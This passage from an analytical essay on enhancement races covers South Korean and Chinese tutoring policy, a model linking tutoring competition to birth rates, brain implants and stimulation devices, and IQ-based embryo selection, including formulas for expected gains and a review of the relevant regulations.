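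Edaily's *서울 학부모 10명 중 8명은 “사교육비 부담”* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Seoul parents who pay for tutoring find the cost stressful, but fewer than 5% plan to spend less. Tutoring closely resembles an enhancement race in this respect, because few parents feel able to stop paying for it.

Anxious parents seem to compete by buying more expensive tutoring rather than more of it. The Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, analyzed 6,807 responses from a survey of children and their parents. Each extra point on a scale of parents' competitive pressure was associated with 2.9% more spending, but not with more hours of tutoring or more hagwons, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What If My Child Ends Up a Failure*. Once tutoring fills most of a child's free hours, parents who want an advantage have to buy better lessons or start earlier.

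In a survey covered by The Asia Business Daily, 24.6% of South Korean children under 2 and 81.2% of 5-year-olds had some form of private education. English academies for small children cost an average of 1,545,000 won a month, more than three times what families spend on private education for the average schoolchild.

### What the lessons achieve and what they cost

Tutoring probably raises test scores, and the curfew study cites supporting research. The most expensive kind is less clearly worth the extra money. One earlier study found that one-to-one tutoring had a positive effect on university entrance, but one too small to distinguish from chance. A childcare policy institute found that tutoring infants and toddlers had minimal effects on their later achievement. Parents could therefore be spending the most where the academic benefit is smallest, much as workers might take a stimulant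 that hardly helps them.

Even real gains in test scores may be of limited use to employers. Jones (2026) argues in *South Korea’s Education System Is Not Producing the Workers Its Economy Needs* that pupils score among the best in the world but that the race for top universities leaves firms short of skilled workers.

The clearest harm to children's health is lost sleep. *Relationships between Extra-School Tutoring Time, Somatic Symptoms, and Sleep Duration* followed South Korean adolescents and found that those who spent more time in tutoring had more physical symptoms and slept less. High school students slept 6.1 to 6.3 hours on weekdays, while experts recommend 8 to 10 for teenagers. More than a quarter of high school students say they sleep in class, according to The Korea Times' *1 in 4 Korean high school students sleep in class* (2026). In China, *Time Spent on Private Tutoring and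 Sleep Patterns of Chinese Adolescents* also linked more tutoring to less sleep, after adjusting for how long the same pupils had slept in an earlier survey. Tutoring may not cause all of the lost sleep, since ambitious pupils might stay up late without it.

### How one family's spending affects another's

Kim and colleagues used rules on hagwon closing times to study whether families spend on tutoring because other families do. Nobody has measured whether German employees take drugs because their colleagues do. Between 2009 and 2015, some South Korean regions began requiring hagwons to close at 10 or 11 p.m. instead of midnight. This mostly affected richer families, whose children were more likely to study late. A 10 p.m. closing time reduced tutoring spending on middle-school pupils by about 9% to 14% among the richest 15% of families.

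Poorer families in the same regions then spent less on tutoring too. When the richest 15% cut their spending by 10%, families in the poorer half cut theirs from about 6% of their household budget to about 5.5%, a reduction of roughly 8%.

This is better evidence of a race than anything on study drugs or nicotine pouches, but it isn't conclusive. When Kim and colleagues controlled for nationwide changes in particular years, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer distinguishable from zero. The method also assumes that the closing times did not directly affect poorer families. In the curfew study, high school students from households with below-average incomes changed their tutoring when hagwons closed earlier, which casts some doubt on this assumption. Kim and colleagues studied middle-school pupils, who are less likely to be in a hagwon at 10 p.m., so the problem may be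 smaller in their data.

#### Tutoring and the birth rate

Kim and colleagues built this effect into a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on educating each one. Spending raises a child's "human capital", or ability to earn. Parents care about the number of children they have and about how those children compare with others:

satisfaction from children = value of having that many × log(child's human capital − 0.078 × benchmark)

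The benchmark is the average human capital of the top 15% of children. If the benchmark is 10, parents subtract 0.78 from their own child's level. For a child at 8, a 10% improvement raises the difference from 7.22 to 8.02, or by 11%. For a child at 2, a 10% improvement raises it from 1.22 to 1.42, or by 16%. Comparing their child with the top 15% therefore gives parents of children with lower human capital a stronger reason to spend.

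Without the comparison, the women in the model, who were born in the early 1970s, would have had an average of 2.45 children instead of 1.92, or 28% more. The poorest fifth of families would have spent 5.0% of their income on each child's education instead of 13.6%, and the richest fifth 6.3% instead of 10.2%. Much of the harm from competition in the model is therefore that parents have fewer children.

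The 28% is an estimate of what would happen if parents stopped comparing their children altogether, which no policy could achieve. It is also of little use for understanding South Korea's more recent fall in births, to 0.78 per woman in 2022, because the women in the model had nearly two children each. Rich families in the model spend 10.2% of their income per child, compared with 6.9% in the data. This could affect the results because rich families set the benchmark.

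In the model, the best policy for the first generation of parents was a 22% tax on private education combined with a monthly allowance of $61 per child. It raised the birth rate by 11% and cut education spending by 39%, but later generations were worse off because they were less educated. This result assumes that tutoring teaches something useful. If pupils mostly learn how to pass one exam, later generations would lose less.

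Kim and colleagues also tried a version in which children compete for a limited number of college places. In that version, a tax alone had almost no effect on births, because it reduced the competition but also made each child more expensive to educate. But this version treats all colleges alike, whereas South Korean families mainly compete for the best ones.

At a conference in September 2026, the researchers suggested taxing the private education spending of high-income families in particular, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's birthrate could have been 28% higher without private education competition* (2026). If poorer families follow richer ones in their spending, the tax would also reduce spending by families who don't pay it.

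### Fifty years of South Korean rules

South Korea's government first tried to remove the competition for school places that created demand for tutoring. It abolished entrance exams for middle schools in 1969 and began assigning pupils to high schools by lottery in 1974. Families responded by hiring tutors to make up for schools that could no longer select their pupils, and students still competed for university places.

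In 1980 the South Korean government banned all private tutoring. Parents who could afford it hired tutors illegally, and the tutors charged extra for the risk. The curfew study concludes that the ban seems to have made educational opportunities less equal. The government gradually relaxed the ban, at first allowing only college students and hagwons to teach, and the Constitutional Court struck down the remaining prohibition in 2000. By then the number of hagwons had grown from 381 to 14,043.

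Officials also offered cheaper alternatives. The public broadcaster EBS produced lectures for the university entrance exam, and the exam used material from them. Hagwons then began to teach the EBS lectures. Schools started offering their own after-school classes in 2006, but about half of middle and high school students from better-off households used both these classes and private tutoring. When universities gave more weight to essays and extracurricular activities, hagwons offered help with those too.

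#### The 10 p.m. closing time

A 2006 law gave regional authorities more power to set closing times for hagwons. The Constitutional Court upheld the limits in 2009, and the government offered rewards to people who reported violations.

The curfew study compared regions that adopted earlier closing times with regions that did not, using data on about 178,000 middle and high school students from 2009 to 2012. Spending on hagwons fell, but neither total spending on tutoring nor total hours fell significantly. Some high school students apparently switched to private tutors. The shift was clearest among households with below-average incomes, although the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. One-to-one and small-group lessons cost nearly three times as much per hour as hagwons, so the rule may have led some families to pay more for less tutoring.

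This result is compatible with the fall in spending that Kim and colleagues found, because they studied the richest families of middle-school pupils over more years.

The closing time helped high school students sleep longer in regions that introduced it, though they also spent more time online. Students from the most privileged families showed no such change.

Many hagwons stay open anyway. *Cram or crime* (Seo and Woo, 2024) describes teachers who supervise "independent study" until 2 a.m. and hagwons that share tips on how to avoid inspectors. Seoul caught 174 hagwons breaking the time limits in 2023, up from 49 in 2020. The increase may exaggerate the trend, because the pandemic disrupted classes in 2020 and the count depends on how often officials inspect. In neighboring Gyeonggi province, a hagwon loses its registration only if officials catch it three times within a year.

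#### Protecting younger children

Recent rules and proposals focus on preschoolers. In March 2026 lawmakers banned the "level tests" that English academies used to select small children. The legislator who led that effort then proposed banning academic classes for children under 3 and limiting them to 40 minutes a day for older preschoolers, according to *Lawmaker targets English cram lessons for toddlers after level test ban* (Jung, 2026). The education ministry also plans to stop academies from teaching academic subjects to children under 3, possibly starting in the second half of 2027.

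Academies have already found ways around the ban on tests. Campaigners who visited them reported that some asked for videos of children speaking English instead, according to The Asia Business Daily.

Narrow rules like these are more likely to survive a court challenge than the 1980 ban was. In 2016 the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld a ban on English immersion in the first two grades of private elementary schools (Chung 2016, *English immersion bans constitutional*).

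### China's ban on tutoring for profit

In July 2021 China announced a "double reduction" policy to cut both homework and tutoring during the nine years of compulsory schooling. It barred companies from teaching school subjects to these pupils for profit, and from raising money on the stock market to do so. It also banned such lessons at weekends and during school holidays. Kim and colleagues describe the restrictions as an attempt to fight falling birth rates.

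China's legal tutoring industry collapsed within months. By early 2022, the education ministry reported that the number of tutoring centers had fallen by more than 90% from about 124,000. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, laid off about 60,000 people and began selling farm produce on livestreams.

The policy left the main reason for tutoring in place, because an exam at about age 15 still decided who could go to an academic high school. Some parents hired tutors in secret, and by September 2021 the ministry was warning about tutors disguised as live-in housekeepers.

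Such a ban makes tutoring more expensive for those who continue. Inspectors can easily find a large class, so illegal teaching moves into private homes, where fewer pupils share the cost of the teacher. Tutors may also charge more because of the risk, as in South Korea after 1980. A poor family that gives up its group class saves money, but its child now competes against children who still have a tutor. Average spending could fall while competition becomes less fair. Surveys are unlikely to show how much the burden on each income group changed, because parents have a reason to hide illegal lessons.

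Births fell after the policy, from about 10.6 million in 2021 to 9.0 million in 2023, but the pandemic and a shrinking number of young women make those years a poor test of its effect.

### Limiting hours or banning the product

South Korea's time limit worked better than either country's ban, though its success was modest. Some teenagers slept more, richer families of younger pupils probably spent less, and the courts upheld it. It also left cheap group classes legal, which matters most to families who can't afford a private tutor. But it didn't add good university places or narrow the gap between good and bad jobs, so most families found another way to compete.

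Limiting working hours in response to enhancement at work would have similar strengths and weaknesses. Inspectors can detect an office that is open late more easily than a pill an employee has taken. But employees who wanted an advantage could still work at home, much as pupils go from the hagwon to a private tutor.

Tutoring is in some ways easier to defend than stimulants. What a pupil learns in a mathematics class can last for years, while a pill wears off within a day. Tutoring also has no direct toxic effects, though it isn't harmless, because pupils lose sleep. But adults can decide for themselves whether to take a drug, whereas parents usually decide on tutoring and their children give up their evenings for it.

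Tutoring is also much easier to observe than drug use. Parents can see the hagwon bus and ask neighbors what they pay, so one family's spending readily influences another's. An enhancement that people keep secret, as most modafinil users probably do, should spread more slowly.

AI tutors could make good individual teaching almost free, which would help poorer families most. But the history of the EBS lectures suggests that families would keep competing. Every applicant would use the free tutor, and parents who wanted an advantage would also pay for something else.

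## Brain devices and embryo selection

Some American companies offer to rank embryos by predicted IQ, which starts the competition even earlier than South Korea's English academies do. Others are building devices that connect the brain to a computer. Both kinds promote their products as a way to keep up with AI.

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, described its mission in 2020 as "If you can't beat em, join em". Alex Blania, a co-founder of the rival Merge Labs, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that a device to help people use very capable AI is "equally important as AGI itself". The founder of the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics said "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too", as reported in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026).

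### Implants for people with paralysis

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the neck down since 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. The implant picks up the signals Arbaugh's brain produces when he intends to move, and software turns them into cursor movements. Arbaugh, who used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth, can now browse the web, send messages and play chess by thought.

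Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy in choosing targets on a grid. In 2024 the company reported that Arbaugh had reached 8, while its engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

Other implants turn attempted speech into text. Willett and colleagues (2023) reached 62 words a minute with a woman who had ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes people, but about one word in four was wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) got 97.5% of words right for a man with the same disease, who conversed at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

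These are wonderful results for people who can't speak or use their hands, but they don't show that an implant would improve a healthy person's abilities. Arbaugh's implant bypasses his damaged spinal cord. A healthy analyst doesn't need this and could probably move a cursor faster with her mouse. The implant also doesn't improve memory or reasoning. Sumner Norman, another co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoring and augmenting function "live on a continuum". That may prove true, but reading glasses have corrected poor sight for centuries without improving normal vision.

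A much faster implant might still save little time at work. Suppose an analyst spends 30 minutes of an eight-hour day typing instructions to AI agents. An implant that made this instant would save her about 6% of her day, and she could get much of the same benefit by dictating.

#### What the surgery risks

The best safety record comes from BrainGate, a long-running American trial of a different implant. Rubin and colleagues (2023) counted 68 harmful events related to the device among 14 participants, who had used it for a total of 33 years. Six were serious, but none caused death, lasting disability or an infection inside the skull. Because the trial had only 14 participants, a complication that none of them had could still affect almost one patient in five.

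Implants can also lose their signal. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of the threads had pulled out of his brain tissue, and Neuralink had to change its software to restore his control of the cursor. In other patients, scar tissue can gradually weaken the signal. A person with paralysis may reasonably accept these risks for the chance to communicate, but nobody has demonstrated that an implant would give a healthy worker an advantage.

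#### How far the companies have got

In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that companies use to seek approval. More than 30 people have taken part in its studies. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and that a successful trial would not automatically let Neuralink sell it.

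Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. It has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others to read brain activity with ultrasound, which reaches much deeper than today's electrodes. The signal would be too faint on its own, so the company wants to make neurons' activity easier to detect by putting proteins into them. That would presumably require gene therapy, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Producing enough of the therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania expects the work to take many years.

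OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts that brain-computer interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. OpenAI could therefore profit both from AI that workers struggle to keep up with and from a device meant to help them keep up.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes plans at the start-up Conduit for a headband that would turn thoughts into text without surgery. Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 when a researcher glances at a chart and feels confused by its labels, and the band prompts an AI agent to fix them. Bashkansky hopes that AI will then stop being a coworker "that you desperately try to keep up with". This is a prediction by someone who had just joined the company, and it includes no measured speed or error rate to compare with typing.

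### Stimulation worn on the head

Unlike implants, devices that stimulate the brain through the skull are already available to healthy people. The cheapest are electrical and use transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). Magnetic stimulation is mostly confined to clinics and laboratories.

Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf cite several encouraging experiments. In one, tDCS helped people detect more targets during a long, monotonous task. In another, it improved people's performance while they learned a skill, and the improvement was still there the next day. In a third, magnetic stimulation reduced mental fatigue in nurses who had just worked a night shift. As with modafinil, tired people may benefit most.

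Pooled results are less encouraging. Horvath and colleagues (2015) combined studies of single tDCS sessions in healthy people and found no significant effect in any of 59 analyses. Critics objected that the review had grouped experiments that were too different and left out too many others. Dedoncker and colleagues (2016) pooled studies that stimulated one region at the front of the brain and found that healthy people responded about 0.1 standard deviations faster.

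If that small effect carried over to the contest between the two analysts, it would raise the user's chance of promotion from 50% to about 53%, which is worth about 1.7. A device that costs a few hundred dollars could then be worth buying if it had no other drawbacks. But a slightly faster key press in a laboratory is weak evidence of better work, and the devices do seem to have drawbacks. Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) found that stimulating one brain area helped people learn a new number system but made them worse at using it automatically, while stimulating another area did the reverse. Steenbergen and colleagues (2016) found that a commercial headset impaired working memory in healthy volunteers.

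People who stimulate their brains at home have no researcher to check where the electrodes go or how long the current runs. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf report that this alarms most experts, partly because the current can affect brain areas other than the targeted one and because people respond so differently. Home use seems to be a niche hobby. The busiest tDCS forum on Reddit averaged several posts a day, and the two most popular YouTube tutorials had tens of thousands of views each. We would expect far more interest if office workers felt they had to use these devices to keep their jobs.

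### How much embryo selection could raise IQ

Embryo selection relies on a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many DNA variants. If parents using in vitro fertilization (IVF) transfer the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over picking one at random is roughly:

average maximum of *n* draws × 15 × *r* ÷ √2

The first term is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The correlation between the score and IQ, *r*, is the square root of the share of variance in IQ that the score explains. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ less from one another than strangers do.

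With five embryos and a score that explains 5% of the variance, *r* is 0.224 and the gain is 1.16 × 15 × 0.224 ÷ 1.41, or about 2.8 IQ points. The table gives the gain for other cases.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

When a polygenic score explains 5% of the variance in IQ, doubling the number of embryos from five to ten adds less than one IQ point, so a more predictive score matters more than a larger batch.

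A gain of 2.8 points is hard to notice in one child. A selected child would have a higher IQ than an unselected sibling about 57% of the time, instead of 50%. If IQ alone decided promotions, the selected child would beat an otherwise equal rival about 55% of the time, which is similar to the average effect of methylphenidate. But the advantage would last for life without a daily pill.

#### Why the real gain may be smaller

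Scores predict less well within families than between them. According to UC Davis, the best score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. A score can pick up DNA variants that are merely common in richer or better-educated families, so it partly reflects the home children grow up in. Siblings share that home, so this part of the prediction doesn't help parents choose between embryos. Using 15% instead of 5% in the formula would inflate the predicted gain from five embryos from 2.8 to 4.8 IQ points. Educational attainment isn't the same as IQ, but scores for both have this problem.

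The same score explains almost none of the variance among people of color. Researchers have built these scores mostly from the DNA of people with European ancestry, and a variant that marks a useful stretch of DNA in one population may not mark it in another. If *r* is half as large in another population, the gain is also half as large. Parents of African or Asian ancestry could therefore pay the same price for a much smaller gain.

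The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but many transfers fail. If the best of five fails and the second-best succeeds, the expected gain falls from 2.8 points to 1.2.

#### What the companies promise

In September 2026 Nucleus claimed that its newest model could find a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. That figure is the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company estimates a gain of about 7.2 points from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one. The model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability among siblings, and using that percentage in the formula for expected gain gives 7.1 points.

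The company's arithmetic is consistent, but its assumptions are disputed. According to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), the computational biologist Lior Pachter objects to Nucleus's assumption that people choose partners without regard to ability. He says it is false for cognitive traits and contradicts the paper behind the calculation. When partners resemble each other, their children differ less from one another relative to the whole population. If partners' scores had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the gain from choosing among five embryos would fall from 5.4 points to about 4.8.

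Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in a British database, but nobody has yet measured the adult IQ of children born after this kind of embryo selection.

A scientist at the rival company Herasight said in 2025 that customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points (Fechtel 2026, *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*). Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives a range of 6 to 9 points. By the formula, a 9-point gain from ten embryos would require a score that explains about 30% of the variance. With 20 embryos, about 21% would be enough, but few patients have that many.

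Nucleus charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF, and press reports in 2025 put Herasight's price at around $50,000. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that the practice is moving ahead of the evidence. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be to be used on embryos. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or withdraw advertisements suggesting it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

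#### Whether parents feel they have to

Embryo selection could spread in much the same way as tutoring. In 2025 Nucleus put up posters in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". Fechtel argues that once such a service exists, future parents have to ask whether they are doing everything they should for their children, a question earlier generations never faced.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans to imagine they were already having IVF and could screen embryos for free. About 38% said they were more likely than not to do so to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Respondents who were told that 90% of people in their position used screening were more willing than those told that 10% did. As with performance drugs, stated willingness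 may overstate what people would actually do, particularly since real screening isn't free.

Any race to select embryos for IQ would be small for now. Only about 2% of American babies are born through IVF. If all their parents selected for IQ and each child gained 2.8 points, the national average would rise by less than 0.1 points. Other families would feel little pressure unless many fertile couples began using IVF to select embryos.

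### When the benefits would arrive

If parents choose an embryo in December 2026, the child would be born in 2027 and graduate at 22 in 2049. The other technologies could reach workers sooner, although the date for implants is a guess.

| Enhancement | State in late 2026 | When it might help a healthy worker |
|---|---|---|
| tDCS headsets | On sale | Now, if they work |
| Thought-to-text headbands | In development | 2027 in Bashkansky's scenario |
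| Electrode implants | In trials for people with paralysis | Probably not before the mid-2030s |
| Ultrasound and protein interfaces | Early research | Later still, if ever |
| Embryo selection | On sale | About 2049 |

Some forecasters expect AI to overtake people long before then. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast may well be too early, but even if AI reached that level 15 years later, the child would still be at school.

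Parents who expect rapid progress in AI therefore have little reason to select an embryo to help the child's future career, since by the earlier calculation even a 20% enhancement would delay AI catching up by only months. A few extra IQ points would matter at work mainly if AI progress stalled, or in jobs that laws or customers reserve for people. Parents might still want a clever child for reasons unrelated to the job market, such as the hope that the child will enjoy learning.

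The main problem with implants is that the hardware stays in the skull while the technology improves. Arbaugh, who received the first Neuralink implant, knew it would be the worst one the company ever made. A worker who got an implant early to beat a colleague could fall behind if the colleague waited a few years for a better one, and catching up would require another operation.

### Rules on brain data and embryos

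Most new neurotechnology laws deal with information about the brain. Four US states (California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana) have added neural data to their privacy laws, which give people some control over what companies collect. California's law covers employees, but Colorado's and Connecticut's exclude people acting as employees, which limits how much these laws help workers.

The MIND Act, which US senators proposed in 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to protect neural data and recommend national standards. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf note that the proposal mentions discrimination at work and covers devices that alter the brain as well as those that read it. Because the act would begin with a study, workers would get no new protection until a further law passed. The European Union has no legislation specifically on neurotechnology, although a few European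 countries have their own frameworks.

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity and calls for explicit consent. It also warns against non-medical use in children and young people.

These rules would help an analyst whose boss wants to record her brain activity during meetings, but they would do little for one who buys a headset because her rival has one. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf find that lawmakers have given much less attention to coercive enhancement than to monitoring, but the two can overlap. An employer that supplied thought-to-text headbands might describe them as a productivity tool while also using them to learn when each employee's attention wandered. In that case, a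 right to refuse data collection would also give employees a way to refuse the device.

Rules on embryos vary more between countries. Germany allows genetic testing of embryos only to avoid a serious hereditary disease or a likely miscarriage or stillbirth. British clinics may select embryos only against conditions that the regulator has approved, which rules out selection for IQ. But patients can ask for their embryos' genetic data and send it to an American company, and the Guardian reported in 2025 that some were doing so. The United States has no federal law against selecting for IQ, and the guidance of its professional societies isn't binding.

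A ban on selecting embryos for IQ responds more directly to competitive pressure than a privacy law does, because it removes the option that parents feel they have to take. However, as with South Korea's ban on tutoring, wealthy families can get around it most easily, here by paying for selection abroad.

### Who can afford it and who takes the risk

Most office workers can afford brain stimulation but not embryo selection, which requires IVF as well as the test. A single IVF cycle in the United States often costs $15,000 or more. In *Optimized Offspring*, an essay on editing embryos' genes, D'Agostino (2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't. For now the advantage is probably too small to add much to what rich parents already pass on through schools, tutoring and contacts. It could matter more if the genetic scores used to choose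 embryos improved and prices stayed high.

The risks of brain devices often fall on patients rather than on people who hope to gain an edge. Patients with paralysis or ALS are testing Neuralink's implants. Merge Labs also plans to begin with medical trials, although it ultimately wants to reach the general public. Patients in such trials have a real chance of benefiting, but they also have the most to lose if a company drops its medical product or stops supporting an old model.

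Embryo selection requires women to undergo hormone injections and an operation to collect their eggs. Women already having IVF take little extra physical risk, but a fertile woman who has IVF only to select for IQ takes on all of its physical risk for a gain of perhaps 3 IQ points in her child. The child bears any side effects of the selection. Some DNA variants that predict more education are also associated with a higher risk of bipolar disorder, so selecting for education could slightly increase that risk. Parents can't easily tell whether they chose well, because they will never meet the children who would have come from the other embryos.
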